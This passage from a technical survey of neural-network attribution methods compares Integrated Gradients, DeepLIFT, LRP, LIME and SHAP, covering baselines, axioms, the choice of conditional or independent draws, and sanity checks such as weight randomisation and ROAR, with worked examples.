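Now suppose the baseline for the example network is (−2, 0) instead of (0, 0). On the line from the baseline to (2, 1), x1 rises from −2 to 2. Its slope is −1 for the first half of the line and 1 for the second, so its average slope is zero and so is its score. x2 still gets 0.5. The zero is correct because the scores divide up the difference between the network's output, 2.5, and its output at the baseline, 2. |x1| is 2 at both ends of the line, so changing x1 from −2 to 2 contributes nothing to that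 difference.

| Baseline for the case (2, 1) | Baseline prediction | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the average input | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| (−2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (4, 0) | 4 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Many cases drawn from the data, averaged | 2 on average | 0 | 0.5 |

DeepLIFT gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients in every row, because each hidden unit has a single input. LRP takes no baseline and always gives 2 and 0.5.

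The first and last rows give completely different scores for x1 because the average input does not produce the average prediction. The two ways of hiding x1 gave different results under occlusion for the same reason. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes versions of both methods that use sampled baselines, called expected gradients for Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP for DeepLIFT. Their scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, which makes them a good choice for explaining why a case is unusual. Both require a separate calculation for every sampled baseline.

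For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing with a black image, because it contains no objects and most networks give it a score near zero. A low score alone is not enough, because a photograph of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed change can also score zero for "elephant", and the attributions would then partly describe the microscope. Random noise also contains no objects, but black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

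With a black baseline, the formula gives every black pixel a score of zero, because xᵢ − xᵢ′ is zero there, even if the network recognises a panther by its dark fur. An average-coloured baseline gives zero to pixels of that colour instead. If the baseline is a blurred copy of the photograph, fine detail can score highly, but blurring hardly changes an even area such as a clear sky, so the sky gets almost no credit even if it helped the network recognise an aeroplane.

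For data other than photographs, the choice of reference input depends on the subject. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues used either the usual frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence, which keep its composition but destroy its patterns. They suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions.

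### Same function, different scores

Sundararajan and colleagues justify Integrated Gradients by axioms, properties that any good method should have. Besides completeness, these include sensitivity and implementation invariance. Sensitivity requires that if the case and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different predictions, that feature must get a nonzero score. Plain gradients fail this in the saturated network. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions.

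They charge LRP and DeepLIFT with breaking the second requirement, and their evidence is a pair of small networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The two always give the same output. When x1 is below 1, both output zero. Otherwise, the 1 has the same effect inside the first ReLU as outside it. At (3, 1), both output 1. With a baseline of zeros, x1 and x2 get these scores:

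| Method | Network f | Network g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, original rule | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, no relevance to constants | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, constants take a share | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |

DeepLIFT's scores differ because ratios of large differences do not combine across layers as slopes do. The last row shows that this criticism does not apply to every form of LRP. When the constants are given a share, the formula equals gradient times input, and gradients do not depend on how a network implements its function. But the scores then add up to 2 instead of 1, so this version does not satisfy completeness.

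The modified rules can produce much larger errors. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) used an image network in which parts of the picture had no connection to the output. Adding a linear layer that left the function unchanged caused LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 to move nearly all of its relevance to the disconnected parts. Such failures are easy to construct because this rule ignores negative contributions. For example, a model that outputs x1 can be given two extra hidden units that contribute 100·x2 and −100·x2. These cancel, so the output at (2, 1) is still 2, but the rule counts only the positive contributions of 2 and 100 and gives x2 98 percent of the relevance.

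LRP's defenders reply that a method can legitimately depend on the network's structure. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that using this structure gives good explanations with very little computation, and that LRP avoids the abrupt jumps of gradients because it does not rely on them. The point about gradients applies only to LRP's modified rules, since the basic rule is gradient times input. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) also allows that attributions may depend on the implementation, although its own definition excludes this.

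Which side is right depends on what needs explaining. If two banks' networks make identical decisions, the banks should give a rejected applicant the same reasons, so the weakness that undermined Garson's formula would also count against LRP here. An engineer who wants to know how one particular network reaches its output may well want an answer that differs between f and g. Even then, a score of 98 percent for an input whose effects cancel poorly summarizes the calculation.

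*Playing the Network Backward* describes precisely what these backward calculations do. It builds on a 2025 proof by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos that the output of a ReLU network is the value of a game between two players. Play begins at the output and moves towards the inputs. At each unit, the player whose turn it is either stops or continues, and the turn passes to the opponent when play follows a connection with a negative weight. When both play as well as possible, an input's slope is the total weight of the routes that reach it on one player's turn minus the total weight of the routes that reach it on the other's.

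In a second game, the players also choose which of a unit's inputs to move to. They receive a bonus for unpredictable play, which leads them to choose at random, with probability proportional to the size of each input's contribution. The resulting routes reproduce the αβ-rule. The number ε becomes the payoff for quitting.

This makes it possible to compare the routes through two networks even when their heatmaps look alike. It also suggests new rules. In tests on a vision transformer, a type of image network, one of these rules placed scores on the right object better than all the other methods tested. Those tests measured only where the scores fell, and a network may rely on the background. The theory also leaves the user to choose α and β.

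### Do the axioms single out one method?

Adding up slopes along any other path from the baseline to the case also satisfies the three axioms of Integrated Gradients. For the function x1·x2, the straight path from (0, 0) to (2, 3) gives each input 3. A path that raises x1 first and then x2 gives x1 nothing, because x2 is zero while x1 changes, and gives x2 all 6.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight path in two steps. First, they cited a 2004 theorem by Friedman on sharing the costs of a joint project, which they read as showing that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, completeness and two further axioms. One is that a feature with no influence scores zero. The other, linearity, is that the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their attributions. Second, they argued that only the straight path treats features symmetrically,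 giving equal scores to two features that play the same role and have the same values.

Both steps had gaps. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn pointed out that the theorem covered a different class of functions from the ones neural networks compute. Repairing it requires another axiom, that no score may be negative if the output never falls as the features move from the baseline towards the case. Even the repaired theorem allows averages over many paths, such as Shapley values. The symmetry argument failed because symmetry restricts a method only when two features have the same value and the same baseline. Lerma and Lucas showed in 2021 that a method can satisfy symmetry by following the straight path in those cases and a different path in all others.

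*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) proves that each of four sets of axioms uniquely identifies Integrated Gradients. One set applies only to methods that use a single path along which no feature reverses direction. It combines symmetry with the condition that scores stay the same when a feature changes units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

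Another set covers attribution methods in general but assumes proportionality, which means that if the output depends only on the sum of the features, each feature's score must be proportional to its value. For ReLU(x1 + x2 − 4) at (4, 1), where the output is 1, Integrated Gradients gives x1 a score of 0.8 and x2 0.2. One could equally argue for 0.5 each, because neither feature produces output without the other. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality makes more sense for investors who share a profit than for the inputs of a model.

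A third set requires that if the output is everywhere at least as steep in one feature as in another, the first feature scores at least as much per unit of change. The fourth specifies the scores for products of powers and extends them to other smooth functions. For x1¹⁰⁰·x2, it gives x1 100/101 of the credit, whereas Shapley values split the credit equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the unequal split fairer because x1 appears in the product a hundred times.

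The LessWrong forum post *Interpretability* argues for Integrated Gradients on the grounds that scores should stay consistent when the same inputs are described in different coordinates. But its proof sketch starts from Friedman's theorem, so it has the same gap as the 2017 argument.

Dividing credit between inputs still requires judgement, even for a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs are 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients and the original DeepLIFT rule both give all the credit to the 1, because raising the 3 would not change the output. Shrikumar and colleagues call this misleading, while Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between giving one input all the credit and splitting it equally "somewhat subjective". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also think a single best method is unlikely to exist, and propose using the less common axioms to decide where Integrated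 Gradients is the right one.

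## Simple substitute models and Shapley values (2016 to 2020)

Integrated Gradients needs a network's slopes, and DeepLIFT needs the values of its hidden units. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods for explaining single predictions, can work from the predictions alone. Both describe a prediction as a constant plus one score per feature. They differ in which other cases they compare the prediction with, and in the example network this difference alone changes the score of x1 from 1 to 0.

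### LIME

A complicated model may be nearly linear close to any one case. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) therefore fit a small linear regression to the model's own predictions around that case and report its coefficients. They call the method LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations.

To explain the classification of a text, LIME makes thousands of copies, deletes random words from each, and runs the model on all of them. Each copy gets a weight that depends on its distance D from the original:

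weight = e^(−D²/σ²)

The number σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. LIME then selects at most K words, often 10, and chooses their coefficients to minimise the weighted squared difference between the regression's outputs and the model's. For photographs, it greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. In 2016, explaining one prediction of Google's Inception network this way took about ten minutes.

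Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models that people can interpret directly, namely logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review of a book or DVD. LIME recovered over 90 percent of those words on average. It also helped reveal a flaw in a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94 percent of held-out messages, but LIME's explanations listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, almost always under "Atheism". On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3 percent.

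In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, three students trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This fault was crude, however, and patches of snow are easy to highlight. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no set of patches can explain why a model calls sepia photographs "retro".

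### How wide is a neighbourhood?

Suppose we apply LIME to the example network at x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, drawing cases from the data and using the two inputs directly. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can replace the smooth weights with a cut-off, so that we count cases within a certain distance of x1 = 2 fully and ignore the others.

| Cases that count | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 |
|---|---|---|
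| x1 from 0 to 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x1 from −2 to 4 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| x1 from −4 to 4 (all cases) | 0 | 0.5 |

In the narrow neighbourhood, x1 is always positive and the network is exactly linear, so LIME gives x1 a coefficient of 1. The widest neighbourhood includes both arms of the V, so the coefficient of x1 is 0, as it was in the ordinary regression. At widths in between, it can be anything from 0 to 1. The coefficient of x2 never changes, because the network is linear in x2 everywhere.

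Keeping the neighbourhood narrow is the obvious remedy, but it can fail completely. *s-LIME* (Gaudel, 2022) found that all of LIME's coefficients were zero at σ = 0.1 on a wine dataset. The version of LIME for tables uses 0.75, with no further explanation. The zeros probably arise because hardly any of the random samples fall so close to the case, so the penalty that keeps LIME's coefficients small outweighs the little evidence left.

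A coefficient can also change sign as the width varies, according to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020). For example, on a wavy curve like x·sin(x) + 10, which *OptiLIME* (2020) uses, a short stretch may rise while the longer stretch around it falls. If the coefficient is zero at the chosen width, LIME omits a feature that matters, which *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) calls "forgetting" the feature. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* recommends a large width, which avoids the vanishing coefficients. But every sample then has nearly the same weight, so the explanation is hardly local.

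### The Shapley value

SHAP replaces the adjustable neighbourhood with a rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide a group's earnings among its members when the value of each member depends on who else is there. Suppose the members join one at a time, and each receives the amount they add to the earnings. That amount depends on the order in which they join, so a member's Shapley value is the average over all possible orders.

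For the function x1·x2 at (2, 3), with a baseline of zeros, the "earnings" of a set of features are the output when those features have their real values and the others are zero. Setting x1 to 2 first leaves the output at 2 × 0 = 0, and then setting x2 to 3 raises it to 6, so x2 gets credit for the 6. In the other order, x1 gets that credit. Each feature therefore gets 3 on average.

With n features, several orders put the same features ahead of feature i, so we can group them. If S is the set of features that arrive before i, |S| is their number and v(S) is the output with only those features present, the Shapley value is

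φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come first and i comes next.

Four axioms lead to this formula and no other:

- Efficiency: another name for completeness, with the empty group as the baseline.
- Symmetry: two members who always add the same amount get the same score.
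- Dummy: a member who never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if two games are added together, each member's score is the sum of their scores in the separate games.

Integrated Gradients also corresponds to a version of the Shapley value, one in which players can join a little at a time. This is why it moves all the features away from the baseline together.

### SHAP

According to Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko were the first to treat features as players in this way, in 2010. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made the approach popular under the name SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. SHAP defines v(S) as the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. With no features known, this is the average prediction. With all of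 them known, it is the prediction itself. The SHAP values therefore add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. (SAGE, described earlier, divides the model's accuracy by the same rule.)

Lundberg and Lee pointed out that LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP all produce explanations of the same additive form, and they proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions within that form. The scores must add up to the prediction, and absent features must score zero. The third condition, consistency, is that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes the same amount or more, whichever other features are present.

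They also compared the methods with human judgement. In one story, a group of three men earns $1 for each correct answer given by its best scorer. The men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so the group earns $5. The Shapley value gives the first man $3, the average of the $5 he adds if he joins before the second man and the $1 he adds if he joins after him. The second man gets $2 and the third gets nothing. In a second story, a sickness score is 5 for a fever or a cough alone but 2 for both together, so each symptom gets ½ × 5 + ½ × (2 − 5) = 1. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This supports the Shapley value as a fair way to share credit, but a fair split need not be the best description of how a network reaches its output.

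### What a SHAP value of zero means

In the example network, the average prediction is 2, because |x1| averages 2 and 0.5·x2 averages 0. At (2, 1), knowing x1 leaves the expected output at 2, while knowing x2 raises it by 0.5. The inputs are independent and the network adds their terms, so the order of arrival makes no difference:

SHAP value of x1 = 2 − 2 = 0

SHAP value of x2 = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5

The output of 2.5 is 0.5 above average, and x2 gets all of the credit. x1 scores zero because |x1| has its average value here. The network still uses x1: at this point the output is twice as sensitive to x1 as to x2, and most of the output comes from |x1|. At x1 = 4, x1's score would be 2, and at x1 = 0 it would be −2. Averaging the absolute SHAP values over the data gives a global score of 1 for each input, so x1 and x2 tie, as they did in the random forest and under permutation importance.

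A Shapley value can also be zero because positive and negative contributions cancel. If the sickness score were 0 for a fever and a cough together, each symptom would add 5 when it came first and subtract 5 when it came second. Both symptoms would have a Shapley value of zero, although removing either one would raise the sickness score by 5.

The reverse can also happen. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows this for functions that switch between linear formulas. Suppose a model outputs x1 when x3 is negative and x2 when x3 is positive, where all three inputs are independent and symmetrical around zero. For a case with x2 = 3 and a negative x3, the output is x1, so x2 has no influence on it. But in half of the orders x2 comes before x3, and learning that x2 is 3 raises the expected output by 1.5, because there is still an even chance that the model will use x2. Averaged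 over all orders, this gives x2 a SHAP value of 0.75.

Amoukou and Brunel prove a more general version for models that are linear within box-shaped regions, and object that SHAP is not a purely local measure. They expect the same problem in ReLU networks, because these are also made of linear pieces. Their alternative, R-LOCO, retrains the model without each feature, groups the cases whose predictions get worse in similar ways, and gives each case its group's average scores. Their criticism is fair if the user wants to know which formula applies to a case, but for a ReLU network the gradient already supplies that formula. SHAP compares the case with the whole dataset, and in that comparison x2 = 3 does make a high output more likely until x3 is known.

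### Cutting the cost

With n features there are 2ⁿ sets to evaluate. Ten features give 1,024 sets, and 30 give more than a billion. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the number of sets has 237 digits. Evaluating each set also takes many predictions, because v(S) is an average over possible values of the absent features.

The simplest way to save time is to try only some of the orders. Shapley himself described an estimate from random samples in 1960, according to *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023). Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP instead turns the problem into a regression like LIME's. It switches random sets of features on and off and fits one coefficient per feature to the resulting outputs. If LIME's penalty is dropped and a set of size s gets the weight

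weight = (n − 1) / [ (number of sets of size s) · s · (n − s) ]

the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values once every set has been included. For ten features, a set of one has a weight of 0.1 and a set of five about 0.0014. Nearly empty sets count as much as nearly full ones, whereas LIME favours the nearly full ones because they are closest to the case. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, which forces the regression to match the model exactly on both.

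This works for the function x1·x2 at (2, 3), for example. The coefficients must add up to the function's output, 6, and each should be as close as possible to the output with only one feature present, 0, so the best fit is 3 and 3.

KernelSHAP can sample a moderate number of sets, but its answers then vary from run to run. Chen and Covert's survey tested the main sampling methods on tree models. On datasets with 10 and 79 features, the most accurate method was a version of KernelSHAP that pairs each sampled set with its complement. With 280 features, methods that took more samples for the features with the most variable contributions did better.

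For neural networks, DeepSHAP, the version of DeepLIFT with sampled baselines, is much faster but only approximates Shapley values. For example, with a baseline of zeros, Shapley values divide the output of min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) equally between the two inputs, but DeepSHAP attributes all of it to x1 if it uses DeepLIFT's original rule. DASP, which tracks the average effect of randomly absent inputs through the layers, is slower but has a smaller error. FastSHAP trains a second network to produce the scores in a single pass, which is useful when there are many predictions to explain.

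Tree models again have an advantage, because the Interventional TreeSHAP algorithm computes their Shapley values exactly, for a given set of baselines, in time proportional to the size of the trees. In 2022, Chen and colleagues knew of no similarly fast, exact algorithm for ordinary deep networks, and they suggested tree models for tabular data partly for this reason.

### What replaces an absent feature?

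Lundberg and Lee's definition uses the expected output given the known features, so absent features must take conditional values, which are realistic given the known ones. These are as hard to generate as for SAGE, so KernelSHAP draws the absent features from the data without regard to the known ones. Lundberg and Lee presented this as an approximation that assumes independent features.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation is right and the definition is wrong. In their example, the model outputs x1 and does not use x2. x1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x2 always equals x1. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two features.

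| Absent features | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn conditionally on the known ones | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Drawn independently of the known ones | 0.5 | 0 |

With conditional values, learning x2 first reveals x1 and raises the expected output to 1, so x2 gets the credit in half of the orders. This still satisfies the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to v rather than to the model, and x2 does add something to v. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's actual features from the numbers typed into the program. Changing one of those numbers leaves the others as they are, so a test of what that number does should draw the others from their usual distribution.

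Their numerical tests also favour independent draws, but add little to the argument. The tests used linear models and defined the correct score as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is exactly what SHAP gives with independent draws.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, answer that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional SHAP gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input, because it is correlated with the features the model used. They suggest that such credit could help an auditor detect a model that relies on a protected characteristic through other columns. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, warn that it might instead lead an auditor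 to conclude wrongly that the model uses a feature it never reads. Both points are valid, since a model can disadvantage a group without reading the column that identifies it.

The case for being true to the model uses loan data. Chen and Janizek's team ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set them to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking from independent draws than with the conditional ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because in their linear model a feature's independent SHAP value is the change produced by setting that feature to its average. The case for being true to the data uses a simulation of the activity of 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined a patient's response to a drug. The model was a lasso regression, which tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP found more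 of the 40 genes than independent SHAP did because it gave some credit to the genes the lasso had dropped.

A faster way to find them was to use an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. It did about as well with independent draws, and fitting it took seconds, compared with six hours to estimate the conditional values.

Conditional values can also be badly wrong when there is too little data. Sundararajan and Najmi consider averaging the model's output over the recorded cases that match the known features. If every value in a case is unique, the only match is the case itself, so whichever feature is added first gets all the credit, and averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score. For the example network at (2, 1), x1 and x2 would get 0.25 each instead of 0 and 0.5. One can also count near matches, but the scores then depend on how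 near they have to be. Another option is to train a second model to imitate the first when some features are hidden, which Chen and Covert consider among the more promising approaches in their survey.

Researchers still disagree about these labels. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) argues that conditional values are true to both the model and the data, but favors independent draws in court and conditional draws in a hospital. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) seeks a compromise between the two approaches, and *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) keeps the independent approach but restricts it to realistic inputs. Janzing and colleagues have the better argument on the narrower question of what a network does with its inputs, because a feature the network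 never uses cannot affect its output.

### The objections of Kumar and colleagues

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, reject both options. Drawing feature values independently creates impossible inputs, as shuffling does, and people can build models that exploit these inputs to make the explanations misleading.

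Conditional draws avoid impossible inputs, but the scores then depend on which columns count as separate features. Take x1·x2 at (2, 3) again, with independent inputs that average zero, and add a column x3 that is an exact copy of x2. The output rises to 6 once x1 and either x2 or x3 have been added. x1 completes the pair in the two thirds of orders where it isn't first, so its score rises from 3 to 4, while x2 and x3 get 1 each. The prediction has not changed, but x1 now seems twice as important as x2 and x3 together. Treating the copies as one feature restores the scores of 3 and 3, but when columns are only partly correlated, someone has to decide which ones to group.

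Kumar and colleagues also question the additivity axiom, which they quote a game theory textbook as calling "mathematically convenient". Without this axiom, the Shapley value is no longer the only solution that satisfies the remaining axioms. Additivity suits models that add up separate terms. When a model instead multiplies independent features that average zero, the Shapley value always divides the product equally among them. For the product of x1 and x2, each feature gets 3 at (2, 3) and also at (0.1, 60).

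Kumar and colleagues' remaining objections concern how people interpret SHAP values. Suppose a model's prediction for a person is 2 − (x − 1)², where x is 1 for that person and 0 on average. The SHAP value of x is 2, which might suggest raising x further, but the prediction is already at its maximum, so any change to x would lower it. SHAP also compares each prediction with the average prediction, which may be an odd baseline because it may be an outcome that no real case has. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP showed and still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. Another study found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

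In reply, Chen and colleagues wrote in 2020 that having two versions is not a critical flaw, because each can be used to answer a meaningful question. The 2022 survey adds that every method has to handle correlated features somehow, and that they also cause problems for regression coefficients. These arguments answer the charge that SHAP is inconsistent, but they don't resolve the problem of impossible inputs or rebut the evidence about misreading. The example of the score at its peak is less damaging because SHAP was never meant to recommend changes, but users who expect such advice will be misled.

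### SHAP in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still compare new methods with SHAP and LIME. Oh (2025), in *A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks*, used the Python packages for both on a small network trained on the Boston housing data. Oh's method passes contributions forward through the network's weights, and for one entry they add up to the predicted price of about 29.1 (in thousands of dollars). In SHAP's results for that entry, the share of lower-status residents raised the price by 2.1, while in Oh's it lowered the price by 8.6. Both results can be right because they use different starting points. The entry's share was 7.5 percent, which is low for Boston, so it raises the price compared with the average entry but lowers it compared with a starting point near zero.

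SHAP can also be used for more than explaining single predictions. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses the distribution of SHAP values to monitor models when the correct answers are not available. It describes independent draws as useful for models with few features and conditional draws as useful for strongly correlated inputs.

Papers also use the same name for different versions. Janzing and colleagues call independent draws "interventional", because they correspond to setting the program's inputs by hand. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses that word for draws that follow the causes and effects among the features, and calls independent draws "random". A paper that reports only "SHAP values" therefore leaves out much of what a reader needs. Chen and colleagues ask authors to state how they replaced absent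 features, which baseline cases they used, how they estimated the scores and whether the estimates had stabilized. Sarpong and Commey propose a similar ten-item checklist for all additive methods, which often give different scores for the same prediction.

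## Tests of whether attributions describe the network (from 2018)

Attribution methods are hard to test because there is usually no correct answer to compare them with. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that anyone who knew what mattered to a network would not need to estimate it. Even for the example network, where we know every weight, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives x1 a score of 2 at (2, 1), the gradient gives 1 and SHAP gives 0, and each score is correct by its method's definition.

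Looking at a saliency map also does little to show whether it describes the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks where the brightness of a picture changes sharply. The edge detector uses no network or training data, yet its output closely resembled some of the maps. An outline of a bird looks like a good reason for the answer "bird", even if the outline did not come from the network. Researchers have therefore tested whether attributions behave as they should if they describe the network, for example whether they change when the network changes.

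### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and compared its attribution maps before and after. They started with the layer nearest the output and randomised one more layer or block at each step until no trained weights remained. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise over 95 percent of its training cases but does no better than chance on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels. They ran the weight test on Inception, trained on ImageNet photographs, and both tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

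In the weight test, maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed considerably, but Guided Backprop maps hardly changed at any stage. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that produces clean pictures by setting negative values to zero at every ReLU unit during the backward pass. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by a Guided Backprop map, hardly changed either. Maps that hardly change in this test cannot help anyone find a fault in what the network has learned.

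In the example network at x2 = −1, the active unit for x2 is ReLU(−x2), which has an output weight of −0.5. Guided Backprop sets this negative value to zero, so it gives x2 a score of zero even though the output's slope with respect to x2 is 0.5.

The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were mixed. A bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the rank correlation between the absolute scores before and after stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. The outline survives because both methods multiply each pixel's value by a slope, and a picture multiplied by random numbers still looks somewhat like the original.

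Even a plain gradient can trace edges without training. Adebayo and colleagues considered a network that applies one 3-by-3 filter across a picture and sums the ReLU outputs. The gradient at each pixel depends only on which of the surrounding units are on. In a uniform area, the same units are on around every pixel, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, this pattern changes, and the gradient changes with it. This happens with a random filter as well as a trained one.

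### When is a map unchanged?

Suppose we randomise the four output weights of the example network and get −0.8, 0.3, 1.1 and 0.6. At (2, 1), gradient times input changes from 2 to −1.6 for x1 and from 0.5 to 1.1 for x2. The ranking reverses if we keep the signs, but if we ignore them, x1 still ranks first and the method seems unaffected by the new weights.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had ignored the signs of the attributions. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in a paper with the same title preceded by *A Note about*. They also found a problem with black pixels, which make up nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST picture. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives these pixels an attribution of zero in any network, trained or random. These shared zeros alone produce a high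 correlation, since two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half of their positions are set to zero in both.

When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the other pixels, the correlation between absolute scores fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was random. This remaining correlation does not show insensitivity, because multiplying the same digit by two unrelated lists of random numbers gives an average correlation of 0.424. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found a correlation near zero for Integrated Gradients on Inception once the last layer was random. The apparent failure of Integrated Gradients therefore came from the test, though unsigned heatmaps can still mislead people.

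Guided Backprop is harder to judge. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that its result depends on the task. A digit is the only object in an MNIST picture, so a correct map might highlight it for both a trained and a random network. They therefore designed tasks where they knew which object a correct map should highlight. In one, many pictures contained a rectangle or a circle as well as a digit. One network had to report the added shape and another the digit, and Guided Backprop highlighted the right object for each. In another task, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while a random network's map highlighted both.

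This shows that Guided Backprop responds to some of what a network learns. But Yona and Greenfeld chose tasks for which the early layers of a trained network would differ from random ones. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) again found that several methods with modified backward passes did not respond to the weights of the higher layers. Both findings would make sense if Guided Backprop showed what the early layers detect but missed what the later layers do with it, which would be a fault in the method.

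Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. The test rewards low similarity between maps, and SSIM, a common similarity measure, depends on how two maps vary together. Maps of unrelated noise therefore get almost the best possible result, which favours grainy gradient maps. A good map should also keep some of its structure when only the later layers are random. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, later layers cannot respond to it either, and the lake should stay dark in the map. In a ResNet, which copies values past some of its layers, randomising one layer may leave the class scores largely unchanged, and an accurate map would then barely change.

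Binder and colleagues also replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph with blurred patches. The regions chosen by Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP mattered much more to the prediction than those chosen by gradients or Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the methods' order in the randomisation test. Binder and several of the others helped develop LRP, and the blurred patches make the photographs somewhat unlike the network's training data, but the group's point about noise doesn't depend on this experiment. They recommend the randomisation test only for detecting whether a map responds to the weights at all. Even used that way, the test counts against Guided Backprop on the networks where its maps stayed the same.

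### Removing pixels and retraining

If removing pixels changes a prediction, the pixels may have mattered, or the damaged picture may just be unlike those the network was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations with a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It ranks the pixels of every training and test picture by their attributions and replaces the top share, say half, with the average colour. It then trains a new network on the damaged pictures and measures its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better ranking.

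They tested attributions from ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and on separate sets of bird and food photographs. They made 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each. For comparison, they also removed pixels chosen at random or by an edge detector.

With 90 percent of the pixels removed at random, the original ImageNet network classified only 0.5 percent of images correctly. Networks retrained on images damaged this way reached 63.53 percent, compared with 76.68 percent on intact images. So most of the drop in accuracy in older tests, which did not retrain the network, came from using images unlike those it was trained on, and a small share of the pixels contains most of the information.

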